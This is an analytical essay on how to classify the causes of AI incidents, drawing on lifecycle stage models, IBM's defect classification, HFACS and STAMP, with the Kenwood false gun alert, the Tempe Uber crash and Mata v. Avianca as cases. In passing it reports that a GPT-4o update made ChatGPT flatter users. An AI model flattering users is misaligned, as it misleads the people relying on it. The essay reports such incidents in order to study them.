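On 20 October 2025, four teenagers were waiting for a lift after football practice outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. One of them, Taki Allen, had been eating crisps. Software from the security company Omnilert, which was scanning the school's camera footage for guns, flagged Allen. According to the students' lawsuit, police arrived with guns drawn, made the four kneel, handcuffed them and searched them (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*).

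According to a timeline published by Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff caught the error and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the cancelled alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first officer arrived at 7:23. The Banner reported that Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal had enlarged the image on a phone and had not noticed the cancellation message.

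Three codes are defensible, and each leads to a different repair:

| Code | What went wrong | Who would act | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model failure | The software took an innocent object or gesture for a gun | Omnilert | Retrain the detector or raise the threshold for an alert |
| Integration failure | Fifteen people received the alert, and the cancellation was easy to miss | The school district | Alert fewer people, and show everyone the current status in one app |
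| Oversight failure | The principal reported an alert that reviewers had already cancelled | The school district and the police | Train staff, and confirm an alert's status before sending officers |

The software was certainly wrong, but it is unclear why. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, while a company spokesperson cited the lighting on the crisp packet and other problems with the image. Each of these causes would need different training images to correct. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms whatever their cause, but the software might then miss a real gun.

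Whether the product works is also disputed. School officials said that it had worked as intended. The Banner reported that the district had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. The detector is therefore useful only as a first filter, and people must check its output. Omnilert's staff also review alerts before passing them to schools, Matthews explains, so this one had apparently passed a human check already.

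Integration failure is the best main code. A detector with this many unneeded alerts was bound to flag someone harmless, and the district's reviewers dealt with the error within two minutes, but their decision did not reach the person who acted. "Oversight failure" fits the principal's part, but on its own it would conceal that the official check had worked. It would also assign responsibility mainly to one person who, according to the inspector general, had tried to contact safety staff. Why the district sent alerts to administrators with no role in reviewing them is an organisational question, which aviation accident schemes treat at a separate level.

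The students' lawyers also allege more than one cause. The Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert* page on the lawsuit, filed on 17 November 2026, lists separate allegations of negligence by the company, inadequate procedures at the schools, and unlawful stops and searches by police. Besides damages, the students want a court to bar the district from using such software until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. These remedies address integration and oversight. The district has retrained administrators and police and accepted the inspector general's recommendations on who receives alerts, how they view them and how often they train. If the incident were coded only as a model failure, none of these measures would address the recorded cause.

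## At which stage did the failure enter?

Safety staff cancelled the false gun alert at Kenwood High School before police reached the students. More often, people notice a fault only after it has done harm. A single "when" field cannot show this difference, so a codebook needs four separate fields for when the fault entered, when somebody could have caught it, when it did harm and when somebody noticed it.

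Two faults contributed at Kenwood, and they have different times:

| | The detector's false alarm | The cancellation the principal missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fault entered | While Omnilert or the district was building or adjusting the detector, on an unknown date | When the district decided how to send out alerts, between 2023 and October 2025 |
| Somebody could have caught it | In testing, or when Omnilert's staff reviewed the image, before 7:04 p.m. on 20 October 2025 | In a drill, or at 7:17 p.m., when the school's police officer could have checked the alert's status |
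| Harm occurred | From 7:23 p.m. | From 7:23 p.m. |
| Somebody noticed it | By 7:06 p.m. | Probably after police arrived |

A coder has to choose which fault to classify before deciding when it entered. The stage at which the fault entered shows whose work needs to change, and a missed chance to catch it shows which check was absent or weak. A long gap between harm and discovery is a sign of poor monitoring.

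Hindsight most affects judgments about when somebody could have caught a fault, because a coder can always imagine a test that would have found it. It is safer to count only checks that existed or were normal practice at the time. By this standard, OpenAI could have caught the flattery in its GPT-4o update before release, because some expert testers already had doubts about the update.

### Where one stage ends and the next begins

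Most stage models are based on the OECD's work. Its framework for classifying AI systems (OECD, 2022) lists six phases, and the OECD added retirement when it revised its AI principles (OECD, 2024). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted the 2022 version in *Audience* (2023), part of its guidance on managing AI risks. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, has a similar model. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) starts later, with data collection.

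| Model | Stages | Distinctive boundary |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2022 | Plan and design; collect and process data; build and use the model; verify and validate; deploy; operate and monitor | Testing is a single stage |
| OECD, 2024 | The same six, plus retirement | Adapting an existing model belongs with building one |
| NIST, 2023 | Based on the OECD's 2022 stages | Testing continues through the whole lifecycle |
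| FDA | Similar to the OECD's 2022 stages, plus real-world performance evaluation | Measuring results in use is separate from monitoring |
| Suresh and Guttag | Data collection; data preparation; model development; evaluation; postprocessing; deployment | No stage for planning or for long-term operation |

These boundaries can change the code for an incident. The developers of the health-care score chose to predict patients' costs instead of their needs. NIST's table of activities, which the software company Domino reproduces, places a system's objectives and assumptions under planning and design, so the choice would be coded there. Suresh and Guttag would place it under data collection, because it determines which label the developers measure. Both codes are valid, but adding the two models' counts together would mix stages that are defined differently.

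In NIST's *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks*, testers check the assumptions behind a design, then the model, and then the whole system once it is in place. Separating these checks helps coders record which chance to catch a fault was missed. Testing the health-care model would not have revealed its fault, because the model predicted costs well. Somebody could have caught the fault earlier by checking whether cost was a fair measure of need. A coder who recorded only "verify and validate" as the missed chance would send the developers back to a test that the model had passed.

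### Seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag link each of seven sources of harm to a step in the lifecycle. They call all seven sources "bias", although they acknowledge the word is overloaded.

| Source | Where it enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | In the world, before anyone collects data | Software learns from ordinary text to associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men |
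| Representation bias | Choosing and sampling a population | About 45% of the images in ImageNet, a dataset for image recognition, came from the United States and 2.1% from India |
| Measurement bias | Choosing and measuring features and labels | Developers use arrests to represent crime, although police watch some communities more closely |
| Aggregation bias | Building one model for groups that differ | General language tools miss the local meaning of emojis and song lyrics in tweets by young people in Chicago |
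| Learning bias | Choosing what training optimises | Making a model more compact costs it accuracy on rare kinds of data |
| Evaluation bias | Testing on unrepresentative benchmarks | Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of two common sets of face images |
| Deployment bias | Using a system for something other than its intended purpose | Courts use a tool for predicting reoffending to help set the length of sentences |

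An earlier version, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), had six sources and did not include learning bias.

The 2021 paper also describes the process as a chain of functions. The first, *s*, samples people or things from a population. Next, *r* and *t* turn the features and labels that developers care about into ones they can measure. Training produces *f*, which predicts the measured labels from the measured features. Finally, *k* computes the evaluation scores, and *h* combines the model's output with other information to produce a real-world decision.

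To find the stage, a coder can work out which function in this chain would have to change to prevent the failure. For the health-care score, that function was *t*, which determines the label. Collecting more records would have changed only *s*. At Kenwood, the fault was in *h*, because the principal made a decision without knowing about the cancellation.

Evaluation bias fits this test less well. A benchmark with few dark-skinned women keeps developers from noticing a face recognition model's errors on that group, but it does not cause those errors. In most incidents, then, evaluation bias is a missed chance to catch a fault that entered earlier. Suresh and Guttag still have a reasonable case for including it, because developers choose and improve models by their benchmark scores, so a poor benchmark can lead them to build a worse model.

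The seven sources can overlap, and Suresh and Guttag describe the process as cyclic. They designed the framework mainly around harm to groups of people, so it is a better guide to the speech recognition systems that made more errors for Black speakers than to the bus crash in Toyooka.

### Inferring the stage from the repair

Software engineers had a similar problem decades earlier, when some companies asked programmers at which stage a defect had entered the code. In *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (1992), Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues objected that the answers were conjecture. They thought the question made a good opinion survey but measured nothing about the development process.

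In their method, developed at IBM, the programmer who fixes a defect also records what kind of correction it needed. Programmers can do this reliably because they have just made the correction. A separate table links each type of defect to a stage. For example, a "function" defect affects a significant capability and requires a formal design change, so it points to high-level design even if a tester finds it just before release. A "timing" defect, which programmers fix by managing shared resources better, points to low-level design. The other six types are interface, checking, assignment, algorithm, documentation, and build/package/merge, which covers mistakes in managing versions of the code.

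"Orthogonal" means that the types are distinct enough that only one fits each defect. The types also have to apply at every stage and to every product so that results can be compared. The researchers started with five types and expanded the list to eight as they moved from a trial to real production.

The method draws its conclusions from the distribution of defect types, not from any single defect. In one pilot, the researchers examined a software component they already knew had a troubled history. In its last six months of development, the number of defects almost doubled, and function defects grew to nearly half the total, although there should have been very few of them by then. This pattern suggested reviewing the design again instead of testing more intensively.

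The same data can reveal weak checks, so the method estimates when somebody could have caught defects as well as when they entered. Function defects should turn up in design inspections and again in function tests. If inspectors find many, function testers find few and system testers find many again, the design is still faulty and the function tests probably missed the faults.

Chillarege and colleagues also record a defect's trigger, the condition that made it surface. For one kind of memory corruption in IBM's MVS operating system, the most common trigger was boundary conditions, meaning values at the edge of what the code could handle. Timing accounted for only 12.4% of cases, although many people at IBM had believed it was the main trigger. Close inspection of the code was therefore a better use of effort than testing on many hardware configurations.

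AI incident coders would benefit from a field for triggers. In Arnold and Toner's imaginary second blackout, a coder who could record the heat wave as the trigger would be less tempted to enter it as the cause.

*Robot Orthogonal Defect Classification* adapts the method to mobile robots, but adapting it to AI incidents is harder because outsiders seldom know what the developer changed, and because companies may repair an AI system wherever it is easiest, for instance by filtering a model's answers instead of retraining it. A coder who relied on Amazon's use of acoustic fingerprints on the Echo would look for the fault in speech recognition and miss the decision to turn on voice purchasing by default. Withdrawing a whole update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, gives a coder even less information about where the fault lies.

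A published repair is still better evidence of the stage than a guess, provided the coder checks whether the repair removed the fault or only blocked its effects. Building a table as useful as IBM's would require many repairs of AI systems in which the origin of the fault is known.

### What the study of 202 incidents counted

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* applied a stage model to incidents from 2023 and 2024. Its researchers took reports labelled as privacy or ethics issues from the AIAAIC Repository and kept 202 after screening. Two coders independently read a first sample, then met to settle their differences and refine the codes. They repeated this weekly for five more weeks. Because they reconciled their labels, the final dataset doesn't show how often they initially disagreed.

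| Stage | Incidents | Share of 202 | Types of incident placed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 29 | 14% | Reuse of people's data to train models; false or biased training data |
| Deployment | 62 | 31% | Reuse of data to run AI features; false or unexpected output; bypassed safeguards; data breaches; sale of users' data |
| Application | 124 | 61% | Deepfakes; stalking and harassment; harmful or unlawful uses of AI |
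| User communication | 10 | 5% | Public figures sharing misleading AI content; unclear terms and policies |

The shares add up to 111% because one incident can involve several issues at different stages. The four counts total 225, 23 more than the number of incidents. If every incident has at least one stage, between 8 and 23 incidents must have more than one.

Each type of incident belongs to one stage, so the coders assigned the stage by choosing the type, without tracing the fault to its origin. For example, a chatbot falsely accused a journalist of serious crimes, apparently because it had confused the journalist with people in the court cases he or she had covered. The study places false output under deployment, but the confusion probably arose in training. In their section on training, the researchers even discuss developers' failed attempts to remove such falsehoods.

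In 28 of the 29 incidents that make up the 14% for training, somebody had reused data for training, often without proper consent. The harm was to the people whose data it was, and the resulting model may have worked perfectly. Only one incident involved false, biased or offensive training data. Bad data may have caused others among the 202, because any that led to false output would appear under deployment.

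The model has no separate stage for planning or design either. The researchers concentrated on training because, among development incidents, those in training were the most common and best documented. One of their examples is a tool that constantly took screenshots to help users find things they had viewed before. They place it under application, although somebody must have decided on the constant screenshots when designing the tool.

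The shares are therefore best read as showing where types of incident appear, which is useful to someone deciding where to look for deepfakes or data breaches. The people who reveal incidents probably add to the emphasis on use, because the largest group of them, victims and the general public, sees systems only from the outside. The study also dates each incident by the year it became public, which may be long after the fault entered or the harm began.

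Its separate codes for causes give a better idea of earlier decisions. Organisational causes, such as a lack of informed consent, contributed to 117 incidents (58%), while technical causes contributed to 25 (12%). According to a whistleblower, one company kept selling self-driving technology despite knowing of safety problems. The stage is again coded as application, but the cause is coded as poor business ethics, which at least points to a decision the company could have made differently.

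Governance documents also emphasize later stages. MIT researchers used a language model to compare them with the OECD's six stages, and found that they mention risks most often in connection with deployment and operation, not data collection. Regulators could not use the 61% for application to justify this emphasis, because that figure does not show where failures originated.

### When the stages are not in a line

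The OECD itself warns that the phases are iterative and not necessarily sequential. Modern AI products complicate these phases in at least four ways, and a codebook needs a rule for each.

When one company trains a general base model and another adapts it for, say, legal research, the first company's deployment is part of the second company's development. The OECD's 2024 phase for building or adapting models doesn't distinguish between the two companies. The legal terms may not help either, because *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of 896 academic papers and over 80 other documents, found no clear and consistent definitions of "AI model" and "AI system".

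Coders should record a stage for each company separately and assign the fault to the earliest version of the model that has it. If the original model also invents court cases when given the same questions, the base developer introduced the fault, and the adapting company missed a chance to catch it. If only the adapted version invents them, the fault entered during adaptation. If nobody can test the original, coders should leave the responsible company as "unknown".

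A provider can replace a model without changing the product's name or telling its customers. Coders who think of the product as a single system will place any new fault under operation. They should treat each update as a new version with its own stages, and record which version was in use. ChatGPT had been in operation for years when an update made it flatter users, but the fault entered while OpenAI was training that update. According to AgileConnection, Orthogonal Defect Classification has a similar field, which records whether the corrected code was new in a release or had existed before. A coder who can establish only that the behaviour changed after release should enter "later version, stage unknown".

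**Continual learning.** Some models keep learning from the data they encounter in use, and the OECD's 2022 framework has a criterion for recording this. The coder should ask whether the model would have failed in the same way at release. If so, the fault entered during development; otherwise it entered during operation, and the lack of any limit on what the model could learn may be a contributing factor from the design stage.

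Suresh and Guttag describe a feedback loop in which a factory owner counts workers' errors but monitors one site more closely, finds more errors there and so monitors it even more. If a model trained on those counts was already unfair to that site at release, the fault entered with the data, and later learning only made it worse.

A model that doesn't learn can also become unreliable because the world changes around it. NIST lists changes in operating conditions and drift in data or models among the reasons to keep reassessing how developers measure a system's performance. If developers could have foreseen the change, such as winter weather for a self-driving car, the fault entered during development and the change triggered it. If they could not, the fault entered during operation, when the people running the system failed to update or withdraw it.

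A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives a language model before the user's first message. The company can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. Suppose a pharmacy tells its chatbot to keep answers short, and the chatbot stops mentioning dangerous drug interactions. The model is the same as before, so "training" would be the wrong code. Coders should treat the new prompt as a design change made after release and test the same model with both prompts. If the warnings disappear only with the new prompt, the fault entered with that change. If they are missing with both, the coder has to look at earlier stages.

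This test requires the old prompt and access to the same version of the model, which usually only the companies involved have. A customer may be able to show that the chatbot's answers changed on a particular day, but an unannounced update to the model could have caused the same change.

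## Can accident-investigation schemes from aviation be used for AI?

A lifecycle stage records when a fault entered the system, but not how far up an organisation its causes go. At Kenwood High School, the principal acted on a cancelled alert, but the school district had decided who received alerts and how. Aviation investigators can code these causes separately with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which has four levels, from the person at the controls to the top of the organisation.

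HFACS builds on psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, which is described in *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) Applications in Transportation Human Factors* (Lv, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 15 years of research. In this model, an organisation's defences are like slices of cheese with holes, and an accident becomes possible when the holes line up. One hole is the operator's final mistake, called an active failure. The others are latent failures, such as poor training or a missing safety check, which may go unnoticed for years.

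### Four levels and 101 codes

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022) divides each level into categories, which together contain 101 narrow codes.

| Level | Categories | Codes | Example of a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors of skill; errors of judgement; known deviations from rules | 13 | Misread an instrument |
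| Preconditions | Attention; state of mind; physical condition; physical surroundings; technology; teamwork; training | 51 | Fatigue |
| Supervision | Unit safety culture; supervisors' known deviations; ineffective supervision; poor planning | 18 | Failure to enforce published rules |
| Organisational influences | Culture; policies and processes; resources; training programmes | 19 | Failure to provide adequate funding |

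Investigators establish the causes of an accident before they look at the codes. They may then choose as many codes as the evidence supports, but must state the evidence for each one in writing. If they have trouble doing this, the code probably doesn't apply.

It would also be useful for an AI codebook to adapt the rule that an investigator who codes a problem with equipment or automation must decide which organisational failure lay behind it, such as buying unsuitable equipment. Anyone who entered "model error" for an AI incident would then also have to enter something about who tested or bought the model, even if only "unknown".

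The boundaries between the scheme's categories have moved over time. Naval Safety Command's *Policy on the Collection and Analysis of Mishap Human Factors Data* records an agreement by the safety bodies of five US armed services to use version 8.0 of the scheme, and lists the changes. Providing unsuitable equipment was classified as a resource problem in version 6.02, a policy problem in version 7.0 and a resource problem again in version 8.0. Misreading an instrument moved from the preconditions to the unsafe acts, so the number of recorded unsafe acts could rise without any change in behaviour. Lv and colleagues warn that overlap between the levels may also make coding less consistent.

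### The Tempe crash at four levels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was in the driver's seat to supervise the software. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's sensor data, video from inside the car and the operator's phone records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) therefore contains evidence for all four levels.

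The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it often treated her as stationary. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking by one second in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car was still travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel.

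A coder using only technical categories would probably enter "robustness" or, in GMF, "Generalization Failure". Either label describes the misclassification, but neither covers the one-second delay, which worked as Uber had designed it. HFACS adds the following, with the closest codes from version 8.0:

| Level | What the NTSB reported | Closest codes |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe act | The operator was looking down towards a phone, which was streaming a television show | Breakdown in visual scan, or extreme lack of discipline |
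| Preconditions | The operator had grown complacent about the automation, and the car gave no alert when it began to hold back braking | Inattention; automated system created a hazardous condition |
| Supervision | Uber could review recordings of its operators but rarely did | Ineffective oversight |
| Organisational influences | Uber had an inadequate safety culture and poor procedures for assessing risk | Organisational culture created increased risk; operation not adequately assessed |

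The code chosen at the lowest level affects the remedy. "Breakdown in visual scan" is an error, which better training might prevent, whereas "extreme lack of discipline" is a deliberate breach of the rules. If investigators found that many operators used their phones, a third code, for routine and widespread deviations, would fit better and shift attention to the supervisors.

Uber's decision to use one operator per car instead of two is harder to classify, because HFACS has a code for insufficient staffing at both the supervision level and the organisational influences level. The military separates these levels largely by command, with unit leaders in the first and headquarters in the second, but a technology company may have no comparable division.

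The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's shortcomings as contributing factors. It made six recommendations, none of them to change the software that detects pedestrians. It addressed two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, and one to an association of vehicle administrators. It also recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system.

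Uber had already changed its software, so the recommendations don't show that the technical fault was unimportant. But the NTSB expected a system under development to fail, and thought the risk depended on the safeguards around it. Uber had weakened two of these safeguards by removing the second operator and by turning off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during tests without fully replacing them. A database that recorded only the misclassification would omit both decisions, although a company testing a different kind of vehicle could learn more from them than from the details of Uber's software.

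### STAMP, CAST and STPA start from control

HFACS has no level for regulators, although the NTSB listed Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Lv and colleagues note that researchers sometimes add levels for such outside influences. In 2004 the safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which doesn't use fixed levels. In STAMP, safety depends on whether the whole system keeps its parts within safe limits, so an accident can happen even if every component works as designed.

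Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, explain the elements of the approach. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on some process and receives feedback from it. The controller also has a model of that process, which may be wrong. The Tempe crash involved at least four controllers:

| Controller | What it controlled | How control failed |
|---|---|---|
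| Driving software | The car | Its model of the road often showed the pedestrian as stationary, and it held back braking |
| Operator | The car, by taking over from the software | The operator was not watching, and the alert came too late to help |
| Uber's managers | The operators | They had recordings to use as feedback but rarely checked them |
| Arizona | Uber's road tests | The state had no safety-focused process for approving tests |

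Investigators apply STAMP to past accidents with a method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). They reconstruct who controlled what, then work out why each controller's actions did not prevent the accident. For accidents that have not happened yet, analysts use STPA (System Theoretic Process Analysis), which has four steps:

1. Decide which losses matter, such as injury or loss of privacy, and which conditions could lead to them.
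2. Draw the controllers, their actions and the feedback they receive.
3. Look for control actions that would be unsafe if they were missing, wrong or badly timed.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action, such as missing feedback.

This approach suits AI better than HFACS in one respect, because it can treat software, people and regulators as controllers without assuming that a human made the final mistake. It is less suited to a database, because CAST produces a diagram and an explanation rather than a label from a fixed list. Someone would still have to code the results before counting them.

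### What happened when researchers tried these methods on machine learning

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues asked 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies for their reactions to STPA and to an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). FMEA lists the ways each function of a product could fail and ranks them by multiplying scores for severity, likelihood and detection.

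The practitioners thought FMEA and STPA would both give their work more structure. They pointed out that FMEA offers no systematic way to consider how people interact with a system. STPA does, but some worried that its control loops would misrepresent social relationships. They also questioned how either method would work for a general-purpose model with many uses or no defined use. One researcher had found it very difficult even to get people to write down a model of an entire machine learning system.

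These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA. The practitioners' comments on their employers are stronger evidence, because every practitioner had been in their job for at least a year. They said product teams had incentives to launch new features, not to look for risks. After an accident, an investigator might code these incentives as a latent organisational failure.

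Rismani, Dobbe and Moon went further and carried out STPA on three AI systems:

- a regression model that warns of sepsis in premature babies
- a reinforcement learning system that sets insulin doses
- image generators that artists use for storyboards

They found that the steps needed only small changes. One was to count losses of things such as creativity and privacy, as well as injury and damage. They wrote a guide called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) for people without training in system safety.

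The unsafe control actions they found fell into three main types: malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of communication or coordination. These types could also serve as broad cause codes for past incidents. For example, the cancellation that the principal missed at Kenwood would be coded as a failure of communication, and Uber's one-second delay as a design decision.

The sepsis system also shows why a diagram of control can be more informative than a label such as "human oversight". Doctors control how they use the software if they may ignore its alarms. But if their hospital requires them to act on every alarm, the software constrains them, and a doctor who follows a false alarm has not simply failed to supervise the software.

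The test of PHASE was limited to three cases, all about possible harm rather than past incidents. One researcher carried out the analyses and the co-authors reviewed them, so it is unclear whether another analyst would have found the same hazards. The work also depended on inside knowledge from sources such as meetings with developers and, for the image generators, eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

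### Where HFACS fits AI incidents badly

Lv and colleagues mention HFACS studies of incidents with unmanned aircraft. They use the Tempe crash to illustrate the scheme's limits but do not code the crash themselves. They think HFACS represents risks that change over time poorly, especially when people come to depend on automation or trust it too much. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* adapts accident analysis to systems that act with little supervision.

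HFACS is difficult to apply to AI mainly because it starts with a human operator. In version 8.0, 27 of the 101 codes describe a person's mental, emotional or physical condition, including decompression sickness. Only one code is specifically for automated systems, and it applies when automation impaired a person's performance. In the Tempe crash, this code covers the late alert but not, strictly, the software's failure to predict the pedestrian's path, because the operator was not relying on that prediction to decide when to brake. An investigator could record this fault only indirectly, for example as a failure by Uber to provide suitable equipment.

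Many AI incidents involve no operator error. The health-care score that predicted cost underestimated Black patients' needs even when hospital staff used it correctly. The first question in the military guide, what the individual did or failed to do, has no useful answer here. Treating the software as the individual would not help much, since software cannot be tired or undisciplined.

A better modification would let the lowest level contain either a person's act or a system's output. Coders could use GMF's technical labels for the output and keep the upper levels of HFACS for the decisions behind it. For the health-care score, they would enter the poor proxy at the lowest level and the industry's habit of judging scores by cost at the highest.

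HFACS is also poorly suited to deliberate harm. It has codes for people who knowingly break rules, but only if they did not intend the accident, so it has no natural code for a fraudster who uses a voice generator to deceive a victim. It could still help classify the developer's part in such a case, such as a decision to release the generator without safeguards.

### What empty upper levels can show

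HFACS is also meant for trained investigators who can collect evidence from inside an organisation. The NTSB took 20 months to complete its investigation of the Tempe crash. In November 2019, Fortune (2019) reported that Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, and had cut back to one operator less than five months before the crash. A coder could have filled in the upper levels of HFACS from this article, but the article relied on the NTSB's investigation, and most AI incidents have no such investigation.

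News reports sometimes reveal organisational causes without an investigation, as in the study of 202 privacy and ethics incidents. But many of those causes were decisions that outsiders could see, such as using people's data without consent. Outsiders would find it much harder to see that an organisation has no safety plan.

HFACS could be useful even if coders often had to leave the upper levels empty, because the gaps would show what reporting lacks. If a database had technical causes for most car crashes but almost nothing about supervision, regulators would know to ask companies for information about supervision. This is a good reason to include the upper levels only if coders distinguish "no evidence" from "no failure". In the military guide, investigators answer whether organisational flaws influenced the accident, and if they answer "no", they have finished. An AI codebook would need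 "unknown" as a third answer.

Without it, the totals would make operators look responsible for more than their share of incidents, because their actions are the easiest to see. Something similar may already happen in studies of road accidents. Lv and colleagues report that HFACS studies of road traffic concentrate on drivers and cover organisations less than studies of aviation and rail do. They suggest this is probably because regulation differs and road traffic lacks central control.

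With hindsight, coders may also be tempted to fill the gaps with guesses about poor risk assessment. The rule that every code needs a statement of evidence is a reasonable safeguard, since the accident alone is not evidence that risk assessment was poor.

A coder would currently have to enter "unknown" at every level for the bus crash in Toyooka. The entry would still give investigators useful questions: whether the operator or safety officer on board could have stopped the bus, what training they had, who supervised them, and how the city and the manufacturer approved the route.

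## Which causes are recorded for chatbots and other generative AI?

When a chatbot invents a court case, people usually say it hallucinated. The word describes a false output that looks like fact. Recording "hallucination" as the cause of an incident therefore doesn't explain why the system produced the output or why anybody acted on it.

### The invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*

One example is unusually well documented because a judge questioned the people involved under oath. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart, and Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim as too late. On 1 March 2023 Mata's lawyers replied with a brief that cited decisions that did not exist. Castel, the judge in *Mata v. Avianca*, set out what had happened in an order imposing sanctions that June:

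1. Steven Schwartz, who wrote the brief, normally worked in state courts. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and assumed was "like a super search engine".
2. He asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and then to supply cases in support. It made them up.
3. Before either this brief or a later filing, he searched for the full text of one case, *Varghese*, and could not find it. He relied on it anyway.
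4. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief after checking its style and grammar but none of its cases.
5. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. Schwartz and LoDuca did not withdraw the brief, and in April they gave the court excerpts that ChatGPT had also invented. They first admitted the cases were bogus on 25 May.

A legal research tool could put an equally convincing false citation before a court for several reasons:

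| Cause | How it contributes | Evidence that would identify it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It generates a plausible case with no source behind it | The model invents cases when given the same prompt and no documents | Connect it to a database of real cases, or train it to admit ignorance |
| A stale document index | The tool's search returns outdated or irrelevant documents, and the model writes an answer from them | Logs of the documents it retrieved | Rebuild the index |
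| A missing check | Neither software nor a person looks up the citation | The tool's design and the firm's procedures | Look up every citation automatically |
| The user's reliance | A lawyer trusts the answer despite signs that it is wrong | Messages or testimony about what the lawyer knew | Train lawyers, and require whoever signs a brief to read the cases |

A citation is false because of a fault in the model or the index, and it reaches the court because a check was missing or a user relied on it. In *Mata*, the model invented the cases, and the index was not at fault because ChatGPT was not searching a collection of cases.

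Bajaj attributes the incident to a missing check, since language models were known to invent citations and the lawyer did not compare the output with a legal database. Castel's findings only partly support this. LoDuca checked nothing, but Schwartz found two of ChatGPT's cases on his research service. He could not find *Varghese* and assumed that it was unpublished or hard to get. Because he dismissed this warning sign, "user's reliance" is the better code for his conduct. An automatic lookup might still have helped, because six missing cases would have been harder to explain away than one.

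### Labels that describe outputs

Schemes based on news reports tend to classify what a chatbot said. One is LILAC (List of Interventions for LLM-Assisted Chatbots), which Stanley and Lettie developed at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and present in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (2024). They searched the AI Incident Database for "chatbot" or "LLM" (large language model), found 135 incidents, and kept the 52 in which what a system said in a conversation led to harm or could have done so. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes LILAC as an analysis of 135 incidents, but that is the number of search results.

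Seven of LILAC's ten categories are for inappropriate outputs:

- false information
- commitments the chatbot's owner did not intend
- information that helps someone do harm
- bad or unhelpful advice
- leaks of sensitive data
- toxic content
- biased recommendations

The other three are for chatbots that present themselves as people or companions. *Mata* is classified under false information, in a subcategory for errors that the user repeats, which at least suggests that Schwartz played a part.

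Incidents in the same category can have unrelated causes. The category for leaks includes a software bug that showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. It also includes GPT-2, an early language model, reproducing names and phone numbers it had memorised from its training data. Programmers can fix the bug, but preventing memorisation requires changes to the data or the training.

The false information category also includes Air Canada's chatbot, which misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement fares. Stanley and Lettie treat false information as another name for hallucination. But the incident happened in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, when company chatbots typically chose from pre-written answers. If Air Canada's chatbot did this, a person wrote the incorrect answer and the chatbot did not hallucinate it.

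These are weaknesses in a cause scheme, but LILAC is mainly meant to help developers choose precautions. It links its categories to 30 strategies, such as using approved answers for sensitive questions, many of which work whatever the cause. MITRE's *List of Interventions for LLM-Assisted Chatbots* has since turned 23 problem categories into instructions for a language model that checks a chatbot's answers. Categories based on outputs suit this task because the checking model can recognise an insult in an answer but can't tell from the answer that an index is stale.

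In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) come closer to recording causes. They coded 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, assigning each incident every "failure mode" that applied from a list of 14. Two researchers did the coding and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Where the failure arose | Incidents | Most common failure mode |
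|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problems with collecting and processing data (86) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56) |
| Release | 9 | Use that developers did not anticipate (6) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |

When lawyers submit invented cases, Li and colleagues code both "Hallucination" and "Improper use", because they judge both to have been necessary for the harm. This describes *Mata* better than either label alone, but it doesn't explain why the model invented the cases. They acknowledge that incident reports seldom establish causes, and call their analysis "strictly correlative".

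### What engineers record

Engineers who run these systems can examine logs and test repairs. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, studied Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. They analysed root causes only for high-severity incidents that had a detailed explanation, and gave each incident one main cause.

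| Root cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
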